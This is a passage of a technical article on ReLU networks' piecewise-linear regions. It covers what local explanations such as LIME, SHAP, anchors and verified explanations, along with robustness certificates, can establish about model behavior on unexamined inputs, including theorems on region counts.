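# What local explanations can and cannot certify about behavior on unfamiliar inputs

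## Linear regions, local explanations and unfamiliar inputs

A local explanation is a simple account of how a machine-learning model behaves near one particular input. A local certificate is a proof that some property of the model, such as an unchanged prediction, holds for every input in a stated neighborhood. Engineers and auditors collect both for examples they already have, usually training or test data. Once deployed, the model receives inputs that nobody examined. How useful the explanations and certificates are for those inputs depends on the model, the inputs, and exactly what was proved.

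A neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) is exactly linear on each of many pieces of its input space. Near almost any input, a short calculation therefore gives a complete and correct description of the network's behavior, but that description stops being valid at the edge of the piece.

### How a ReLU network collapses to one linear function

A ReLU takes a number z and returns max(0, z), so positive numbers stay the same and negative ones become zero. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues date its proposal to 2000 and its first use in neural networks to 2010 (*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, 2025). It is now the most common choice for the nonlinear part of a network.

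A network arranges these units in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies the ReLU to every entry of the result. The multiply-and-add step is an affine map, meaning a linear function plus a constant (people often just say "linear"). The last layer usually has no ReLU. With two hidden layers the whole network is

f(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

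Without the ReLUs this would be one affine map, however many layers it had. All the bending comes from units switching on and off.

For any given input, each unit is either on, with a positive output, or off, with output zero. The list of which are on and which are off is the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the ReLU has only a trivial job left: it multiplies the entry of each "on" unit by 1 and the entry of each "off" unit by 0. Put those ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D for each layer, and the network becomes

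f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ · x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃)

The product in front of x is a single matrix and the bracket is a single vector. All inputs with the same activation pattern share this matrix and vector, and together they form an activation region. Each unit adds one linear inequality that these inputs must satisfy, so the region is convex and has flat sides. The matrix is the derivative of the network in that region, so the gradient at one interior point gives the exact slope across the whole region.

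*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes a small network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units. In one activation pattern, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. This pattern holds where x > 0 and y > 0 (from the first layer) and y > x (from the second), and the output there is −x. The network has seven activation regions but only three different affine functions, because neighboring patterns can produce the same function. Partly for this reason, the literature has at least six definitions of "linear region" that do not agree.

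### A network with two units

The gap between local and general knowledge already appears in a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)

The first unit switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 1, so the output is 0 for negative x, equal to x between 0 and 1, and equal to 2 − x above 1.

Suppose the training points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At all three, the first unit is on and the second is off, so the collapsed formula is f(x) = x. "Output equals input" is therefore an exact explanation at every point from 0 to 1, including the training points. At x = 3, this explanation predicts 3, but both units are on and the network gives 3 − 2·2 = −1.

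More training points between 0 and 1 would not have helped. If the weight −2 is replaced with any other number a, the network max(0, x) + a·max(0, x − 1) has the same outputs on the whole interval and the same slope inside it, but its output at x = 3 is 3 + 2a, which can be any number. Someone who has the weights can quickly compute f(3) if they know that 3 will be an input, so the difficulty is with inputs that nobody thought to check.

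### Explanations as a region and a function

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define a local explanation of a model f at an input x as a pair (R, g), where R is a region containing x and g is a simple function meant to match f on R. Their definition is for classifiers, but it also works for numerical outputs. In the example above, R is the interval from 0 to 1 and g(x) = x.

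The choice of R matters as much as the fit of g. If R contains only x, a constant g fits perfectly but gives no information beyond the model's prediction at x. If R is the whole input space, g has to match the model on every input. Local mass, the probability that a new input from the data distribution falls in R, measures where an explanation sits between these extremes.

A gradient explanation fits the form once we specify a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg read it as a linear g on a small ball around x, but the method doesn't set the ball's radius. For a ReLU network, the activation region containing x is a natural choice for R, since g is exact there.

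LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works on any model that one can query:

1. Switch parts of the input on and off at random (words in a text, patches in an image) and record the model's output for each altered copy.
2. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly the weight fades.
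3. Fit a linear function g with only a few nonzero coefficients to the weighted results.

The weights fade without reaching zero, so LIME's R has no boundary, which causes problems in practice. Two years later, the same three authors described a sentiment model for which LIME gave the word "not" a positive influence in one sentence. A reader who assumed the same influence in a second sentence would have been wrong about the model, and the explanation didn't show where it stopped applying.

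Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) address this in *Anchors* by making R explicit. An anchor is an if-then rule. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both occur, the model predicts a positive review. On numerical data, R is a box and g is a constant. A rule qualifies if a large enough share of the altered inputs that satisfy it, 95 percent in their examples, receive the same prediction. The rule therefore matches the model on nearly all of these inputs, but an exact match is seldom proved, and the percentage depends on how the method generates the altered inputs. Users can tell where the explanation applies, because an anchor makes no prediction for inputs that do not satisfy its rule.

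*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the model's output at x and its average output among the input features. Each feature's share is the change in expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, the share of feature j is its weight times (xⱼ − the average of xⱼ). In the two-unit network, with the three training points as the background, the average output is 0.5, so at x = 0.8 the single feature receives 0.3. That value is correct, but it doesn't come with a set of nearby inputs or a function to apply to them.

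*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including KernelSHAP (a standard way of estimating Shapley values), all fit a simple function to the model over some neighborhood. But KernelSHAP's neighborhood consists of versions of one input with features turned on or off, which is not a region of the original input space. The same is true of LIME's, so both methods fit the (R, g) form more loosely than gradients or anchors do.

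### Margins, Lipschitz constants, shift and safety cases

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin at an input is the gap between the two highest scores. If the margin is small, a small change in the scores could flip the prediction.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change. It is local if taken over a limited set and global if taken over all inputs. The two-unit network has slopes 0, 1 and −1, so its global constant is 1. Together with the value f(0.8) = 0.8, that constant implies that f(3) lies between −1.4 and 3. This range is wide but contains the true value, whereas the linear explanation gave no range. Calculating the range requires the global constant, which depends on the function's behavior over all inputs.

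Distribution shift is a difference between training and use in the distribution of inputs or labels. In their LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. Its explanations highlighted words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class. That cue would not help with posts from elsewhere that had different headers, so the classifier was exposed to distribution shift. An unfamiliar input is one outside every region that anyone examined beforehand, and it can occur without any shift. The value 3 might be a rare draw from the same source as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, or a sign that the source has changed, but the rule "output equals input" is wrong for 3 in both cases.

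A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines the use of safety cases for advanced AI, dates their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". Because a safety case covers an operating environment, it has to cover unseen inputs, so local evidence can support it only with an argument that the evidence extends to those inputs.

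### Four things "certify" can mean

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn of a gap between what users think robustness certificates guarantee and what they actually guarantee. Some of that gap arises because the word "certificate" covers several different claims.

One claim is that g equals the network on R. When the network uses ReLU and R is an activation region, this follows from the collapse formula. For other models, the claim usually has to be weakened to approximate equality. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, search for the largest box around an input on which a given explanation stays above a chosen level of accuracy. Because they assume only query access to the model, their guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

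Another claim is that the prediction is stable on R. This is what most work on certified robustness proves. In the form given in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), every input x′ within distance ε of x must receive the same class as x:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that this is a special case of certifying an explanation, where g is a constant. For any other g, a stable answer doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, or the reverse. If the two-unit network is used as a classifier that answers "yes" when f(x) > 0, its answer is stable from just above 0 to just below 2, although the explanation "output equals input" fails beyond 1. If the threshold is 0.5 instead, the explanation is still exact from 0 to 1, but the answer changes at x = 0.5.

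Stability is also weaker than correctness on R. A stable prediction is correct throughout R only if the true label is constant there too, and no calculation on the network can establish that. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87 percent of test images, the classifier provably kept the original image's correct label when every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then made changes within that limit that turned one digit into another, as judged by human labelers. The model agreed with the labelers on 60 percent of the examples made by an automated procedure and 12 percent of those made by hand. The proof was valid, but the neighborhood was large enough to contain different digits, and the certificate guaranteed that the model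 would give them the same label. Digits are a simple task on which unusually large radii are possible, so the figures may not carry over to other tasks, but proving stability does not prove correctness on those tasks either.

General results are discouraging for the most ambitious claim, that the same holds outside R. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) points out that proofs for one set of neighborhoods imply nothing about the rest, and that a finite set cannot practically cover a space of many dimensions. Han and colleagues prove a related theorem about explanations. However well a simple function fits the model in one neighborhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any function of its kind could achieve over all inputs. In the two-unit example, every linear explanation is off by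 at least 2/3 somewhere in the range from 0 to 3, and "output equals input" is off by as much as 4. The theorem guarantees that a neighborhood with this much error exists, but it doesn't establish how likely real inputs are to fall there.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation at one point x can teach someone about the whole function. They start from the functions that the person considers possible and keep those that agree with the known prediction at x, then narrow this set to those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first, where complexity is how well functions in a set can match random labels at sampled points. If the person knows only that the function is differentiable and bounded, a gradient is never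 informative. The proof works by bending any candidate function in a tiny neighborhood of x until it has the required gradient, without changing its values at the sampled points. But if the function is known to be linear, the prediction and the gradient determine it completely.

Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative when the function has small enough slopes and curvature, or when the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighborhood. A ReLU network provides such a guarantee within each activation region, but without further assumptions we learn only about inputs inside that region. Some properties can be proved for all inputs. For small image classifiers, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen prove that the classification is stable wherever the margin exceeds a computed bound. They need the bound because inputs next to a decision boundary can always flip. They analyze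 the entire network and don't rely on the training points. Evidence gathered around training points supports claims about other inputs only when combined with some further fact, such as a limit on slopes, a probability that inputs fall inside R, or an assumption about how the inputs may change. The following sections examine how far each kind of evidence supports a claim about inputs outside R.

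## Exact calculation at one input

Anyone with the weights of a ReLU network can work out the linear region around an input from a single run. The run gives the activation pattern, and the collapse formula then gives the affine function.

The same numbers determine the region's boundary. Each hidden unit applies its ReLU to a pre-activation z, which is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. While the pattern stays fixed, every z is an affine function of the network's input, even in the last hidden layer. The region is the set of inputs for which z > 0 at every unit that is on and z ≤ 0 at every unit that is off. A network with 1,000 hidden units gives 1,000 inequalities, though some usually follow from the others.

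All this takes little compute. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) puts it at about d + 1 times as many multiplications as an ordinary run, where d is the number of inputs. For a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, that is equivalent to about 785 runs. Classifiers usually end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the border between two classes is still flat inside each region.

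### A worked example

The small two-input network described earlier computes f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)). One set of weights that does this, with three units in each hidden layer, is

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(y), h₃ = ReLU(−y)

k₁ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), k₂ = ReLU(h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₃)

f = k₁ − k₂ + k₃

At the input (1, 3), the first layer has pre-activations 1, 3 and −3, and the second has 2, 3 and 0. The units h₃ and k₃ are off and the rest are on, so k₁ = y − x, k₂ = y, and f = (y − x) − y = −x. The inequalities reduce to y > x > 0, which implies the others.

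At the input (3, 1), the explanation "the output is −x" predicts −3. But y − x is now −2, so k₁ is off and the network outputs −k₂ = −1.

### Distance to the nearest wall

A move from x to x + d inside the region changes a unit's pre-activation from z(x) to z(x) + ∇z(x)·d, and the unit reaches its switching point when this sum is zero. A dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths, so |∇z(x)·d| ≤ ‖∇z(x)‖ · ‖d‖. A move shorter than |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖ therefore cannot bring the unit to zero, while a move of exactly that length, straight toward the wall, does. The distance to the nearest wall is the smallest of these values over all hidden units:

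r(x) = min |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖

Gradients in later layers change when an earlier unit switches, but this doesn't affect the minimum. Along any straight path from x, all gradients keep their calculated values until the first switch, so no unit can switch before distance r(x). Units with a zero gradient, such as k₃ above, cannot switch inside the region, so the formula omits them.

At (1, 3), the distance is 1 for h₁, 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 for k₁, and 3 for h₂, h₃ and k₂. The explanation is therefore exact within radius 1, and the nearest boundary is the line x = 0. The straight path to (3, 1) instead leaves the region through the line y = x, at (2, 2). The region can extend far beyond the radius. Here it continues upward without limit and includes (1, 1000).

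Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, measured wall distances on the Iris data, which consist of four measurements on each of 150 flowers, with every measurement rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The median distance for test flowers was 0.145 in a network with 12 hidden units in two layers and 0.109 in one with 28 units in three layers. However, they divided |z| by the length of each unit's weight vector, which equals the gradient with respect to the input only in the first layer. In later layers, the result is a distance between outputs of the previous layer, not between inputs. If the earlier layers magnify changes tenfold, the true distance is a tenth of the calculated one, so an explanation may fail well inside the reported radius.

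Training can also encourage a network's derivatives to stay stable over larger regions, and *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proposes an objective for this. One step of the algorithm finds a region around a point where the linear approximation provably holds, and another step expands it. The algorithm uses a relaxation of the problem to scale to realistic models, and the paper illustrates the method with residual and recurrent networks on images and sequences.

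### OpenBox

Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, repeats the calculation for every training input and stores one affine classifier, with its inequalities, for each distinct activation pattern.

The researchers tested OpenBox on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. One network separated ankle boots from bags, and another separated coats from pullovers. Each had ten hidden units and was trained on 8,000 pictures. LIME was too slow to process all the test pictures in 24 hours, so the researchers compared the methods on 600 per pair. OpenBox reproduced the networks' probabilities exactly, as algebra guarantees, so the comparison mainly measures LIME's error. LIME's predictions were somewhat off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

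Another test compared each picture's explanation with that of its nearest neighbor, the most similar picture available. For about half of the pictures, the two explanations were identical because both pictures lay in the same region. For the rest, the explanations differed, even though the networks had only ten hidden units.

The researchers also trained versions with sparse, nonnegative weights. In the version for coats and pullovers, a single region contained more than 98 percent of the training pictures, so one linear classifier described the network's behavior on nearly all of them. The constraint barely reduced accuracy on test pictures, from 86.8 percent to 86.7 percent.

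### Exact results along a line

Exact calculation can also cover infinitely many inputs if they lie on a line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) describes an algorithm, ExactLine, that cuts the segment between two inputs into pieces on which the network is affine. At the first layer, it solves for the points where each unit's pre-activation reaches zero and cuts there. Each piece enters the next layer as a straight segment, so the algorithm can repeat the same step.

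In the two-input example, the segment from (1, 3) to (3, 1) has two pieces, which meet at (2, 2). The output falls from −1 to −2 along the first piece and rises back to −1 along the second, so someone who checked only the two ends would miss the change.

For a fixed number of layers, the number of pieces grows at most polynomially with the number of units per layer. The algorithm often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along a line of head-on approaches, they found a band of distances where the network recommended "strong left", with "weak left" on either side. Their sampled plot had missed this band. On other lines, they found that the network could recommend a weak left turn toward an intruder in an area behind and to the left of the aircraft. The results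 are exact on each line but don't cover the space between lines.

ExactLine can also check integrated gradients, a popular explanation method. This method averages the gradient along the straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Users normally estimate the average from 20 to 1,000 points. On three networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the estimates differed from the exact values by 24 to 45 percent on average. The exact calculation needed one gradient for each linear piece, an average of about 2,600 to 14,000 per image, depending on the network.

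### A test of the linear account of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a tiny, deliberate change that makes a network misclassify it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such examples exist because networks are too linear. They assumed that the tangent plane at an image matches the network's output around it. Their argument also led to a simple attack, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign.

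Sotoudeh and Thakur traced the line segment from an image to its adversarial version. If the assumption held exactly, both ends would lie in the same linear region, but the segments crossed many regions. In normally trained networks, segments in the adversarial direction passed through a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as segments in a random direction, and the middle half of cases fell between 0.99 and 1.76.

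A looser version of the theory would still hold if the many regions had nearly equal slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the segment, and found an average error above 250 percent. The tangent plane therefore doesn't describe the network accurately over such distances. The error is weaker evidence against the claim that the gradient explains the attack, because the total change in output depends on the sum of the gradients along the path, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the cases they studied, a step chosen from the gradient at the image changed the class, so the gradient was still a useful guide to direction outside its own region.

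Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance. Sotoudeh and Thakur do not settle whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or being robust gives it fewer pieces.

### Exact maps of two-dimensional slices

In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini extend exact calculation from a single input to a chosen part of the input space. They write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables (here, whether each ReLU is on) can only be 0 or 1. A standard solver then lists every activation pattern that occurs there. For each pattern, the method returns the affine function and the region where it holds.

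Dethise and Canini's main example is Pensieve, a network that selects the bitrate for streaming video. It has 25 inputs and two hidden layers, with 768 and 128 units. They fixed 23 inputs at their average values and varied the other two, the amount of buffered video and the network throughput. The resulting map showed that the chosen bitrate never fell as conditions improved, but that it jumped from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second, skipping the available 1,200.

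In Dethise and Canini's examples, solving took between seconds and a few minutes, but the time has no upper limit and was hard to predict from a network's size. They say the method doesn't apply to vision or language models. The Pensieve map is exact only while the other 23 inputs stay at their averages, which will seldom happen in real video sessions.

### Rules for control policies

The inequalities that define a region can serve as an explanation. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses them to explain control policies, which are networks that choose an action for an autonomous system.

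To explain why the network chose an action, the algorithm starts with the inequalities of the activation region and adds those that make the chosen action's score the highest. It then solves one linear program per inequality and removes any that the others imply. The remaining inequalities form a rule that guarantees the action.

To explain why the network didn't choose another action, the algorithm first checks whether the network chooses that action anywhere in the same region. If it does, the explanation is the inequality that compares the two actions' scores. Otherwise, the algorithm flips one unit in the activation pattern, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the network can choose the other action. It then reports the inequalities that differ between the two regions.

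In the worst case, this search checks all 2ⁿ patterns of n units. Woods and colleagues expect it to stop much sooner, but they report no experiments. Each inequality usually involves every input, and they concede that the explanations are "arguably not very satisfying". The search also minimizes the number of flipped units, which can differ from minimizing distance. From (1, 1000) in the two-input example, the regions where x < 0 and x > y are each one flip away, but the first is at a distance of 1 and the second at about 706.

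Solvers normally use rounded arithmetic, so a result that is exact in theory may depend on tiny numerical errors. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) addresses this by having the solver output a certificate that a separate program can check with exact fractions. To show that one inequality follows from others, the certificate lists nonnegative multipliers for the others. In the two-input example, multiplying x > 0 and y − x > 0 each by 1 and adding them gives y > 0, which proves that y > 0 is redundant.

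### Verified explanations

A verified explanation identifies input features that are enough to fix the network's prediction. A set S of features qualifies at an input x, with tolerance ε, if the network gives the same class to every input that equals x on S and differs from x by at most ε in each other feature:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for i in S, and |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for j outside S, implies argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x)

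Suppose the two-input network answers "yes" when f < −0.5. At (1, 3), f is −1, so the answer is "yes". With ε = 0.75, holding x at 1 guarantees this answer, but holding y at 3 doesn't, because x could fall to 0.25. The explanation is therefore x alone. With ε = 2.4, y can fall to 0.6, which is in another linear region, but the answer stays "yes". With ε = 2.6, y can fall to 0.4 and the answer changes, so the explanation needs both features. A verified explanation can cover several linear regions because it guarantees only the class, not the value of f.

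The set of all features always qualifies, so the aim is a smaller set. Most methods look for one from which no feature can be removed. Finding the smallest set overall is harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that for general networks this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which places it at least one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. The usual procedure is:

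1. Hold every feature fixed.
2. Release one feature and ask a verifier whether the class can change when this feature and all those released earlier vary by up to ε.
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, leave the feature free. Otherwise, hold it fixed again.
4. Repeat for the next feature.

The verifier calculates bounds on the scores over the whole set of allowed inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU on and one with it off, and calculates the bounds again for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so verifiers have a time limit.

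*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that speeds up the procedure. FaVeX first tests features in batches. It also reuses the splits from earlier questions and starts each search for a counterexample where the previous one ended. On the smallest network tested, this cut the average time per image from 183 seconds to 21.

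On larger networks, the verifier often ran out of time. With a limit of 60 seconds per question, the standard procedure found no counterexamples on two convolutional networks, so any of the pixels it held fixed might have been irrelevant. De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition so that undecided pixels also vary in later questions. This made counterexamples much easier to find, and the explanations grew by less than 3 percent.

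The table gives their averages for MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last two rows use the new definition, and their ReLU counts are for color-image inputs.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Pixels in explanation | Time per image | Images tested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds | 100 |
| Two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds | 100 |
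| Convolutional, 3 layers | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes | 10 |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes | 3 |

The rows use different values of ε, so the growth in explanation size isn't due to network size alone. For the largest network, the explanation covers more than half of the image. The verifier found counterexamples for 207 of the explanation's pixels and could not decide about the other 249. Each CIFAR-10 image took nearly two hours on a network of the same design, compared with seven hours under the standard definition. Both convolutional networks were specially trained to be easier to verify, and De Palma and colleagues describe them as small compared with those in many real applications.

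Approximate methods can handle other designs. *FAME* (2026) produces explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10. It still proves that these explanations are sufficient, but they may include unnecessary features. It also measures the worst-case gap between them and minimal explanations.

Verified explanations apply to few new inputs, because the held features must match exactly. The explanation for the largest network covers a new digit only if the digit matches the original in all of the roughly 457 held pixels. Many pixels in these images are black, which makes a match somewhat easier. But if an explanation holds even one feature that varies continuously, such as a temperature, the explanation's local mass is zero.

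### Correctness and other regions

Exact calculation proves what the network computes on R, including its mistakes. Dethise and Canini trained a network to imitate a known function of five inputs. The function used different inputs in each of four areas and ignored the rest. The network's exact weights mostly matched this design, but in several places an irrelevant input had more weight than a relevant one. The researchers could recognize these errors because they had written the function.

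Chu and colleagues examined a coat that their network had classified as a pullover with high probability. The exact weights showed that the mosaic pattern on the cloth matched more features of a pullover than of a coat. This calculation helps to diagnose the error, but detecting the error required the dataset's label.

The calculation also leaves every other region unexamined. For boots and bags, OpenBox found 78 activation patterns in a network with ten hidden units. If the weight vectors of the network's eight first-layer units are linearly independent, those units alone can form all 256 on-off combinations somewhere in the input space, so the 78 patterns are not a complete list. OpenBox can calculate the correct affine function for a missing pattern and add it to the list, but only after a picture with that pattern arrives.

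## Theorems on the number of regions and the difficulty of checking them

If someone could complete OpenBox's list of activation patterns for a network, the local explanations in the list would together describe the network on every input. Whether anyone can complete it depends on how many regions the network has and how hard it is to find the ones that no sample has reached.

### One hidden layer

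In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary. The boundary is a point for one input variable, a line for two, and a hyperplane in general. These boundaries divide the input space into the regions.

With two inputs, one line cuts the plane into two pieces, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line meets the other two at two points, which divide it into three stretches. Each stretch splits one region in two, so the total rises to 7. A fourth line adds four more, for a total of 11. In n dimensions, m hyperplanes make at most

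1 + C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. For ten units and two inputs, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take the formula from a 1975 result by Zaslavsky. Hyperplanes reach the maximum when they are in general position. For lines, this means that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. Random weights almost always satisfy this condition.

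Three units have eight on-off patterns, but the formula gives only seven regions in the plane. If the units switch on where x > 0, y > 0 and x + y > 1 respectively, no input can turn on the third while the first two are off. With at least as many input dimensions as units, every pattern can occur and the formula gives 2ᵐ.

### Folding in deep networks

A unit in a later layer receives inputs that already bend, so its own boundary can bend wherever it meets an earlier unit's boundary. This allows far more regions. Montúfar and colleagues explain the effect as folding. For example, the output of the earlier two-unit network, f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 at x = 2. The inputs 0.3 and 1.7 both give 0.3, as if the interval were folded in half, so the next layer computes the same result for both. If we double the output and apply f again, the result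 rises and falls twice between 0 and 2, which makes four pieces. Each further layer of two units doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers, with 20 units in total, give 1,024 pieces between 0 and 2, each about 0.002 wide. A single hidden layer of 20 units gives at most 21 pieces on the entire line.

For a network with n inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, all at least n, Montúfar and colleagues prove that some choice of weights gives at least

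⌊n₁/n⌋ⁿ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n⌋ⁿ × [1 + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, n)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two inputs and three layers of 32 units, that is 256 × 256 × 529, or about 35 million. One hidden layer with the same 96 units can have at most 4,657. The absolute ceiling for any ReLU network is 2 to the power of the number of hidden units, because each unit is either on or off.

A network with this many regions keeps at least as many after a small enough change to its weights, because each region has some volume. Such networks therefore occupy a nonzero share of all possible weight settings, but Montúfar and colleagues note that this share may be very small.

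### The average count

Typical networks have far fewer regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that for random weights and a large enough cube of inputs, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)ⁿ / n!

where N is the number of hidden units, n is the number of inputs (no larger than N), and T is a constant. Depth matters only through T.

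The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with one input, where a boundary between regions is a point at which some unit's pre-activation reaches zero. For one unit to create many boundaries, its pre-activation has to cross zero many times. If the unit's constant b is random, this is likely only when the pre-activation swings up and down over a wide range, which takes steep slopes. The ten-layer folding network, for example, has slopes of 512 and −512 between 0 and 2. Small swings can cross zero many times only if the weights are carefully coordinated to keep the swings around zero.

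The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The weights have a continuous joint distribution.
2. The constants b have a continuous distribution, even when all the weights and the other constants are known.
3. The typical size of each unit's gradient stays below a fixed limit.
4. The distribution of the constants is not too concentrated at any value.

The theorem also excludes networks that reuse the same weights in several places, such as convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for them. It allows the weights to depend on one another, so it can in principle cover trained networks. But T depends on the limits in assumptions 3 and 4, which are not guaranteed to stay moderate during training.

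Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions during training and compared the counts with a rougher estimate from a heuristic argument, Nⁿ/n! for the whole input space. For networks trained on MNIST, they counted the regions crossed by the plane through the all-black image and two random training images. The estimate for such a plane is N²/2, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. The counts started near the estimate, dipped slightly early in training and then recovered. They didn't grow exponentially in any of the architectures.

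Ordinary digit recognition might not need many regions, so the researchers also tried tasks where more regions would help. They gave some MNIST images random labels and trained networks to memorize them. They also trained a network with three layers of 32 units to memorize random labels for random points in the plane. The estimate for this network is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, compared with the 35 million that the folding construction can reach. Memorization increased the number of regions, but only by a small factor, and training failed when there was too much to memorize.

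### Why a small count is still vast

The low counts come from planes and lines. The number of inputs is the exponent in the formula, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs. A network with 96 units has fewer units than inputs, so Hanin and Rolnick's bound becomes 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, the number of all conceivable on/off patterns. A single hidden layer of 96 random units reaches this bound. The 60,000 training images can fall in at most 60,000 of those regions.

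The number of regions grows further when there are more units than inputs. For 10,000 units in one hidden layer and 1,000 inputs, the last term of the binomial formula alone exceeds 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The average-case theorem shows that depth usually doesn't increase the number much, but a network of this size still has too many regions to list. Real inputs may be concentrated in a small share of the regions, but this has to be measured.

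### Six definitions

The counts above mix two kinds of region. This is harmless for random weights, because neighboring activation regions then almost always have different slopes, but in other cases the definition matters. Stargalla and colleagues identify six commonly used definitions. The table applies them to the two-input network max(−y, min(0, −x)).

| Name | What counts as one region | Number |
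|---|---|---:|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region with full dimension, so not just a line or point | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest division into flat-sided convex pieces, fitted together along whole sides, with one affine function on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
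| Closed connected region | The same for closed sets with full dimension | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs that share one affine function, connected or not, if they have full dimension | 3 |

The number of regions never increases from one row to the next. Another of their examples has nine open connected, eight closed connected and seven affine regions, so the last three definitions can also give different counts. The first two definitions depend on how the network is built, and the other four depend only on the function it computes. Two networks that agree on every input can therefore have different numbers of activation regions.

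Confusion between definitions has led to mistakes. Stargalla and colleagues point out that one published algorithm for counting closed connected regions, once slightly corrected, counts open connected regions instead.

### Exact counting

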